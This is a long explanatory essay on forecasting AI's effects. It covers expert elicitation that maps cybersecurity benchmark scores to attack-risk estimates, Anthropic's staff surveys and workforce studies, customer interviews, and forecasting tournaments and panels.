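The hardest part is converting a test score into a probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for one stage of an attack, creating malicious software. It uses Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles that includes the time the fastest human team took to solve each one.

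The researchers invited 20 people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, from think tanks, universities, companies and government bodies. Nine came to a two-hour online workshop and seven stayed to the end. The analysis left out two people who had misread the question, so the published estimates for the third of the five puzzles come from only five people.

The experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed at this stage without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied. They then looked at five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each, they estimated the chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest one the group's AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it. One expert answered 75% for the easiest puzzle and changed it to 30% after the discussion.

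The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles. Much of that spread came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and that an AI good at hard puzzles would make up for it. The other pointed out that a puzzle is a single well-defined problem, while real attacks involve many connected ones, and that few people know how to get the most out of an AI.

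Both groups had the same information about the AI, so they disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Murray and colleagues conclude that experiments measuring uplift directly would help, but more puzzles of this kind won't.

The experts also asked how well defended the target was and how long the criminals had. The workshop materials didn't specify either, so some of the spread probably comes from people imagining different attacks.

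### Nine attacks, one human panel

The full models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cover nine kinds of attack, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. The team chose these with four security experts and added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real security flaws that companies had paid people to find.

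The team asked 43 security experts to join a new panel, and nine agreed. They gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. This procedure is a variant of the Delphi method that doesn't require consensus. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

Modeling ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies required up to 50 such estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The work takes weeks or months, so the human panel covered only this one kind of attack.

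The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which may explain part of the difference. Some experts seem to have found the task tiring or confusing. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

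Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts barely adjusted their ranges.

### Language models as stand-in experts

For the other eight attacks, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. On the ransomware model, the only one where a comparison was possible, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times Claude's. If the human panel is right, the estimates for the other eight attacks are probably too low.

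In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the Cybench workshop with language models and compared the models' answers with those of the two human groups. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's report.) On average, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried group by 5.0 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This shows that GPT-5.1 gives answers a reasonable expert might give, but not that they are right, because GPT-5.1 must differ from the other group by at least 11.6 points and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

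The models did well on a test with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 to predict it from the other systems' scores. Their predictions were off by about 5 points on average. But predicting one test score from others is much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

Five personas also give less varied answers than five people. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round, and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's answers. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel built on one model is therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and its narrow spread makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

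In one case the language models had misread the question. The information sheet for ransomware gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when there is one, but four of the five personas on each model started from the two figures multiplied together, $165,000. Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimate was within 6% of the human median. The $165,000 figure is 70% below the full payment, the same as the largest gap SaferAI found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That could be a coincidence, but it is worth checking whether the same misreading caused that gap before concluding that language models inherently tend to give conservative estimates of quantities.

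### What the nine models found

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models. None of the four factors contributed the most to the rise in every attack, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most.

In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. Claude's explanation was that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the apparent reduction also arose because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI. In the invented example, the average harm was $59 million with a wide range and would be about $35 million with a very narrow one, so expected harm can fall by 40% while every best guess stays the same.

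The largest increase was for fraud by amateurs using deceptive emails. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI can deceive people. Claude's explanations referred to AI's known skill at writing personalised emails, so the estimate seems to come mostly from Claude's general knowledge rather than the test scores. The estimate may well be right, but a better score on Cybench would be a poor reason to raise it.

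### Where attackers spend their effort

Google DeepMind uses attackers' costs instead of probabilities. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven representative kinds of attack, then looked for the phases where AI could reduce those costs the most.

Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat each phase without AI. For seven of the attacks, two experts made estimates and saw each other's reasoning, while for the other six, one expert made estimates and another commented. The researchers call a phase a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of an attack's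 total cost.

Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. If AI made the preparation free, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If it instead made the cheapest phase free, which accounts for about 3% of the cost, the budget would pay for only about 3% more attacks. However, one case can change the averages considerably. Leaving out the SolarWinds breach of 2020 cuts the final phase's share from 18% to 11%. The 13 cases were also exceptionally damaging, so ordinary cybercrime may have a different pattern.

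Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model DeepMind tested in early 2025, solved 11 of 50 challenges and is long out of date. The cost shares don't depend on which model was tested, so a defender could combine them with results for a newer one.

They also show a difficulty with SaferAI's formula. Its models sometimes give the information-gathering and preparation stages a 100% chance of success, because an attacker who fails at them never launches the attack. These stages roughly correspond to the two phases that account for more than half of the cost in DeepMind's study. An AI that cut preparation from three months to a week would not change *P*, so experts would have to remember to account for it by raising the number of attackers or attempts. SaferAI prefers probabilities because costs mix time, money and knowledge, but it regards the two approaches as complementary.

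### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct only if experts estimate each one assuming the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and an attacker has a 90% chance of success against them at each of four stages. The other half are careful, and the chance at each stage is 30%. The average chance at each stage across all companies is 60%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.6⁴, or 13%. The true success rate is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is 33%. It is higher because an attacker who gets through the first stage has probably found a careless company, so the chance at the second stage is 75%, and it rises further at each later stage. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional estimates, but making them consistently for up to 14 stages is hard even for someone who knows the work well.

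### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The models follow only one route per attack, so they tend to exaggerate how much a single defence helps. Suppose that, in the invented attack without AI, a new defence halves the chance of success at one stage, so that *P* falls from 6% to 3%. The model predicts that harm will also halve. But if attackers can switch to another route with a 5% chance of success, harm falls by only a sixth.

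Defenders adapt as well, but SaferAI leaves this out because it expects attackers to adopt AI sooner. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argues that such omissions matter more than the details of any stage. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses rise, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find faults in their own software, although they may be slow to fix them. The formula treats the number of attacks, their success and the damage as independent, a limitation SaferAI acknowledges. Modelling the links between them would mean asking experts for more estimates.

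The critic would rather describe the AI to security experts and ask them directly how much damage to expect in a year. SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each of them imagine a different scenario. It also cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved people's estimates.

But the critic's answer seems strong. If experts agree on each stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, and in SaferAI's method the modellers have already decided that for them. SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to correct the detailed ones, but it says it hasn't had the time or money.

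### Checking the estimates against real attacks

According to Murray and colleagues, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't visibly change, that is significant evidence against the model. This test is hard to apply, partly because the models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards. Flat losses and rising losses would be equally ambiguous. If losses stayed flat in 2026, for example, the experts might have overestimated AI, but criminals might also have been slow to adopt it, safeguards might have blocked them, or companies might have improved their defences.

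A fair test would need the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, for one kind of attacker and one kind of target. Those figures are rare even for attacks without AI, because attackers seldom publicise failures and many victims keep quiet. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also turns capability tests into risk estimates, and it attributes its high uncertainty to a small sample and fragmentary evidence.

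SaferAI chose benchmarks on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% that autumn. Models now score at or near the maximum on tests of this kind, and SaferAI's critic doubts that such scores are much use for judging the potential impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An AI that barely solves every puzzle now gets the same risk estimate as a far more capable one.

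SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including larger simulated networks and records of incidents. Each new test needs a new set of expert estimates, which is a strong practical reason to use language models for the estimates, despite their faults. One advantage of saturation is that the disagreement between the two workshop groups can now be tested. In early 2025, they were arguing about a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest puzzles. Such systems now exist, so a controlled experiment in which people attempted that stage with and without one could show which group was closer.

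## AI companies as their own subject: staff surveys, work records and customer interviews

SaferAI needed security practitioners to explain how an attack unfolds, but in AI research, someone who trains language models for a living is both a practitioner and an AI specialist. If forecasts go wrong mainly because practitioners and AI specialists lack each other's knowledge, forecasts about AI research should be unusually good. AI companies can also study their own staff with records that no outsider can get, although they sell the product they are studying.

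### Eight researchers in 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews for Epoch AI with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. The UK AI Safety Institute paid for the work. Owen asked the researchers how they spent their time, how much of their work they expected AI to automate within five years, and what it would mean if AI passed certain tests.

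The eight researchers described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and interpreting the results. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, which seem to take little of a project's time. Writing and debugging code takes far more, even for senior researchers who also manage people, so all eight expected AI to speed up the engineering part of research first.

The eight researchers disagreed about how soon AI could automate their work. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected a modest effect, and the other four expected something in between. One researcher called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

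They also disagreed about what a test result would mean. One test was to change a language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, so that it computed only some of the connections. A researcher who had spent at least a month on such variants said an AI that could do this would automate 60% of his time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If the AI's part took no time, the first researcher would work 2.5 times as fast, while someone who saved three days in a three-month project would work about 1.05 times as fast. Both knew the job and the technology, but their projects were too different for either estimate to represent AI researchers in general.

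One of the researchers raised a problem that a benchmark score would not show. When an agent tests a new method and reports that it failed, it may be unclear whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake. If agents botch 30% of experiments without noticing, a researcher who trusts them will drop 30% of the ideas that would have worked.

Two years later, the optimists look closer to the truth. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon pass tests like the ones Owen showed them, but by February 2026 most of Anthropic's own tests of this kind had become too easy for its best model. Although the eight knew how to build AI systems, most of them evidently didn't know how good the next ones would be.

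Epoch AI later tried to list the work in more detail in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. Epoch's staff drew up the list from published work and brainstorming, and asked readers to report missing tasks. They also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. They know AI well but don't work inside the leading companies, so even here the raters were partly outsiders.

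### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document about what the model can do and what risks it poses. These cards have included a staff survey since at least May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the survey comes after automated tests on tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler.

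The survey became more important as the tests became too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The question was whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job, or could within three months given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't easily do so, and therefore that the risk of it automating any kind of research was very low.

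Sixteen people is a small sample for a decision like that. If a tenth of the staff had got the model to do a junior's work, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

How a company combines the answers matters too. For Claude Opus 4.5, three months earlier, Anthropic had used a majority rule. The model was below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Under this rule, a model could be cleared even if seven of the 16 people on a panel said it could do the job. That seems wrong, because people differ a lot in how well they use AI, and one employee who has gotten the model to do the job is better evidence of what it can do than nine who haven't. The productivity half of the rule relies on people's estimates of their own speed, which METR's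 trial with software developers showed can be badly wrong.

The threshold has also changed. Anthropic's February 2026 policy singles out AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up "the work of large, top-tier teams of human researchers", according to Business Today's *AI that can replace entire research teams* (2026). A model that can't replace a junior can't replace such a team, so a "no" in the survey is still reassuring, but a "yes" would leave the question open. A survey is a poor way to settle it because no employee does the work of a whole team. Records of the whole company's work are a more natural source of evidence.

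### What employees said in 2025

Anthropic's first study of its workforce, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), still relied mostly on what employees reported. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. They recalled the earlier figures in the same survey, so the growth depends partly on how well they remembered their old working habits.

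Anthropic notes that merged pull requests per engineer rose 67% when it adopted Claude Code, its coding agent, which roughly fits the 50%. But the number of pull requests can grow much faster than the amount of finished software. Employees also estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude. That work adds to output without saving time.

More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. The interviews were more informative about what Claude lacked. One engineer said it lacked "intrinsic information that I just have" about how the team's code works, and often found it quicker to do a task than to explain it. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like one from a talented junior, and thought only an experienced person would spot the problem. Even these people, who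 help to build AI, have tacit knowledge that they can't easily pass on to it.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, added the company's own records. They used personnel data, logs of agent activity, calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews, and they talked to 17 employees, as Dominguez (2026) describes in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. (A companion survey compared the views of 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 American adults, according to Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*.)

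By August, the agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents first worked more hours than people in March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives the month as May.

In Claude sessions, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. An infinitely fast model would therefore shorten a session by 20%, while people answering twice as fast would shorten it by 40%. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck.

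That is probably right, but waiting time is a poor measure of how much output the company loses. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, points out in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of an engineer's attention. With three agents, she is fully occupied and gets through 12 of these rounds an hour, and each agent spends a third of its time waiting for her to finish. If she starts seven more agents, she still gets through 12 rounds an hour because she has no more attention to give, and each agent now waits 80% of the time. For each hour she works, the total hours that sessions are open rise from three to ten, but her output stays the same. A count of agent hours that left out the waiting would be two per hour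 of her work in both cases.

Wilmers and colleagues also calculated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They took the number of tokens (the word fragments that models produce), counted each as 0.75 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
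|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading the engineers' output, about 8.5 million tokens per person, would take longer than a week, and an agent that wrote twice as much to reach the same answer would double that time. But engineers don't need to read all of it, since automatic tests can check much of the code. The finance figure is more worrying, because reading even a quarter of the output would take more than ten hours a week.

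"Meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents or having one agent check another, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and to 29% in the infrastructure group. Bot Mutiny presents the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the figure comes from summaries of chats, so it doesn't cover what people do away from Claude. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

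Some of this is easier to understand from the employees' comments than from the logs. One engineer compared the agents to a group of children, in which one asks for help opening a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. She has to look at every request to find out whether it matters, and a faster model wouldn't change that.

### Output and hiring

The evidence on output is more limited. Software engineers' commits rose fivefold in six months, each salesperson closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts per person. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools, so the gain doesn't come just from hiring better people. But something else could have changed at the same time. For example, sales staff may have closed more deals because more companies wanted the product.

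These counts also don't measure how valuable the extra work was. A forecaster would learn more from the number of features customers used than from the number of commits.

Hiring records show what managers decided. Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. The company tripled in size and hires more technical staff than before, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), so a smaller share of hires need not mean fewer juniors hired. If technical hiring had also tripled, the number of juniors hired would not have changed, because 27 out of 100 is 27% and 27 out of 300 is 9%. But job postings for juniors have dropped sharply since December 2025, which suggests that demand for them has fallen.

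Anthropic attributes the shift to AI, and its managers increasingly look for judgement and the ability to work independently. Their hiring decisions are relevant to the question in the system-card survey. A manager who stops hiring juniors has acted on her opinion of what AI can do, so that opinion is more credible than a survey answer. But she may only think that the salary is better spent on a senior engineer with ten agents, which is a weaker claim than that a model could do a junior's job alone.

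### Interviews at 58 customers

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the same researchers held 66 anonymous, face-to-face interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies were all in the United States and included hedge funds, law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. The researchers deliberately chose a varied set of companies, so the paper's percentages describe these 58, not the economy as a whole.

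The fullest account is *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. The researchers sorted the uses of AI that interviewees mentioned by who gained, how valuable the interviewee thought the use was, and how much the company had reorganised. Among the uses for which interviewees said who gained, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, mostly by relieving them of tedious work, and 1% gave employees more rest.

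The uses interviewees valued most tended to involve more reorganisation. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so one person could take a product from idea to release. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning to write a daily progress report for clients. An agent now does that, and he spends the time talking to clients about the project's larger problems.

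This fits the model of chained tasks, in which AI brings little benefit until a firm rearranges the work around it, but it doesn't show that reorganising caused the gains. Companies may reorganise only around uses that already work well. The same interviewee also supplied both ratings, and a manager who has just merged four jobs into one has a reason to call the result valuable. Records of output from before and after the change would be much stronger evidence.

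Interviewees also described obstacles unrelated to the model's ability. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, then dropped the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment tool with AI, but a commercial one cost $30 to $100 a month, and she didn't want her recruiters to have to maintain software.

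AI use can make extra work for people who never chose to use it. Staff at one company called long AI-written documents "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of instructions that a colleague sends to the IT team. If a document takes the sender one minute to produce and six recipients ten minutes each to understand, the recipients lose an hour in total, but surveying only the sender would show a gain.

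### Workers who kept the time

An executive told the researchers that his employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some people at companies he had invested in were working only half a day.

Other employees had more to protect than free time. When two partners at a law firm asked a legal assistant how he got AI to draft better letters than his colleagues did, he didn't want to share his method, which he considered his own trade secret. Companies often need experts to write instructions for an AI system and grade its work, and one such employee compared this work to building his own coffin.

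Employees who hide the time AI saves them distort the figures a forecaster would want. The estimate that 1% of uses gave employees more rest is probably too low, since those who gained rest had good reason not to report it. Managers will also underestimate what the AI can do if they never see half of its benefit. Practitioners have the right information, but they could lose their free time or even their jobs by sharing it.

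One company hoped that an AI tool for checking documents would double its reviewers' speed and let it cut the next year's planned hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers got down to two minutes per document while others still took more than ten, and management considered offering gift cards as an incentive. The slower reviewers may not have wanted to do twice the work for the same pay, and they may also have been catching errors that the faster ones missed. The company would need to compare error rates to find out, but it had already based its hiring plan on the assumption that reviewers could speed up without missing more errors.

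### Fewer hires and few layoffs

Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating positions and laying people off, so a forecaster who tracked only layoffs would have missed nearly all of the change. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Nine companies also cut outside contracts for work such as software development and customer service.

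Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average. Such estimates are guesses, because none of the companies had run its business at its present size without AI. Start-ups also have an incentive to tell investors and suppliers that they are efficient.

### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic benefits when people believe the tool it sells greatly increases productivity. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the workforce study and its framing, as it came out when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market as early as November.

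But the company's interests differ from one study to the next. In the system-card survey, a finding that the model can't do much would suit the company because it supports a judgement of low risk. On jobs, the company's people disagree in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that lasting job losses may be intrinsic to the technology, while its economist Peter McCrory wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market, as Fortune (2026) reports.

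Findings that don't suit the company deserve more weight. Claude grenades and unwanted AI emails make Claude look bad, so Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate them. The fourfold estimate from start-ups deserves more suspicion because it makes Claude look good. Even if everyone reported honestly, the sample would still be biased, because every company in it was a paying customer. Nobody interviewed the companies that tried Claude and gave up, though they could have explained what stops AI from being useful.

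### From an AI company to a law firm or hospital

Anthropic says its engineers are in a privileged position because they get the newest tools early and work in a relatively stable field. Their work also suits AI agents, because tests can check code in seconds and engineers can usually undo a bad change.

Even within Anthropic, the engineers aren't typical. The legal, policy and trust staff have access to the same models, but by the reading-time estimates their agents write only about a sixteenth as much as the engineers' agents. A law firm probably has more in common with these staff than with the engineers. It also has partners who are liable for mistakes and, often, clients who pay by the hour, so finishing sooner can reduce its income. A hospital may need a radiologist's signature to be paid for a scan, however many agents have read it.

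The six-to-one ratio is therefore no guide to either workplace. The shift in the bottleneck probably carries over better, since reviewers also fell behind at the software company that doubled its pull requests. McCrory says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight more valuable on those tasks. In a hospital, a senior doctor would often provide that oversight. A forecast for that hospital should start with how many hours she has free and how long a proper check takes, both of which her department can measure now.

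The checking also requires people who have learned to do it. At one law firm in the customer study, AI can write first drafts that junior lawyers used to write. The firm worried that juniors would never learn to judge a draft, so they now revise the AI's drafts together with senior lawyers. A forecast based on the hours saved in drafting would leave out the time this takes senior lawyers.

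## Forecasting panels: domain experts, AI specialists and trained forecasters

Radiologists, software developers and Anthropic's staff each know one kind of workplace. A forecasting panel puts the same questions about AI to several groups. Each question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so researchers can later check which group was closer. In the meantime, they can work out what the groups disagree about.

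### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

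By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists their subjects as bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. The institute found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well across all 38, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

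To compare forecasters fairly, researchers need a scoring rule. A widely used one is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 9.7% for an event that happened scores 0.82, a forecast of 24.6% scores 0.57, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty, because someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by answering 30%.

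However, the two averages cover only outcomes that happened, which favors forecasters who expected a lot of progress. Suppose three of ten possible milestones are reached. A forecaster who gave all ten an 80% chance does very well on those three, but her average score over all ten is 0.46. Another who gave all ten a 25% chance scores 0.21, which is much better.

Both groups expected too little AI progress, so the experts, whose figure was higher, were probably closer on AI. Superforecasters may have offset this by doing better on other subjects, or the differences may be due to chance. The AI questions also overlap, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. The 38 questions therefore contain less information than 38 independent questions would.

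The institute also wanted to know whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy. The groups' long-term forecasts differed widely. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Because the groups scored equally on short-term questions, those scores give no reason to prefer either estimate.

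### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's 339 experts at launch. They chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

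One question is what share of American working hours will be assisted by generative AI in 2030. The share was about 4% in late 2024. The median expert's central estimate for 2030 was 18%, and the median member of the public's was 10%. Experts also give a low and a high estimate for questions like this, assigning a 25% chance that the true figure falls below the low one and a 25% chance that it falls above the high one. They explain their reasons in writing, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

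Hardly any of the panel's members seem to do the jobs it makes forecasts about. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on a survey about AI in science, divides its 277 expert respondents into 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The first two categories include practising AI researchers. No category covers nurses, lawyers or accountants, although a few individuals have other relevant experience, and at least one mathematician answered the question about mathematics.

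Murphy and colleagues found that the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. This agreement could mean the forecasts are sound, but all four groups probably read many of the same reports about AI, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between an economist and a hospital manager would be.

By September 2026 the panel had completed at least nine surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the ninth survey's estimate that the chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Those forecasts can't be checked yet, but one from the fourth survey, in late 2025, was too low. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters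 Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The miss was less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that 33% is five problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. Still, the experts were off by five years about a test that many of them understood well.

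### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. In August and September 2025, the panel's experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof fits the short wording of the question and came 14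 months after the survey, ahead of the earliest date. A forecaster quoted by LEAP noted that the full rules required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Alpöge's account suggests that the proof also meets this condition. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

However, some of the low forecasts partly reflected the prize's rules. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it makes an award, and many sceptics argued that this ruled out 2027 and made 2030 very difficult, however good AI became. A forecaster who thought the question required an award could have expected a proof in 2026 and still answered close to zero for 2027. The median of 10% therefore combines expectations about AI with expectations about when the institute would make an award,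 and the two can't be separated.

LEAP reports that one expert's written reasons cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. A specialist on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but couldn't do creative mathematics. That may have been a fair description of the models of 2025, but the question was about later ones. The optimists often relied on a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, but that was the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, not the Riemann hypothesis.

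Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise is weak evidence against the panel. But its forecasts of programming scores and the tournament's forecasts of AI progress were also too low. Forecasts of AI's effects on people's work have instead been too high. For example, specialists predicted that AI would speed up experienced developers, but it slowed them down, and all three groups overestimated novices' success in the biology trial. Perhaps forecasters tend to underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and overestimate how much of that improvement reaches people at work, though too few questions have been resolved to be sure.

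### What economists disagree about

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that such forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this by asking about the two things separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the invited experts completed it.

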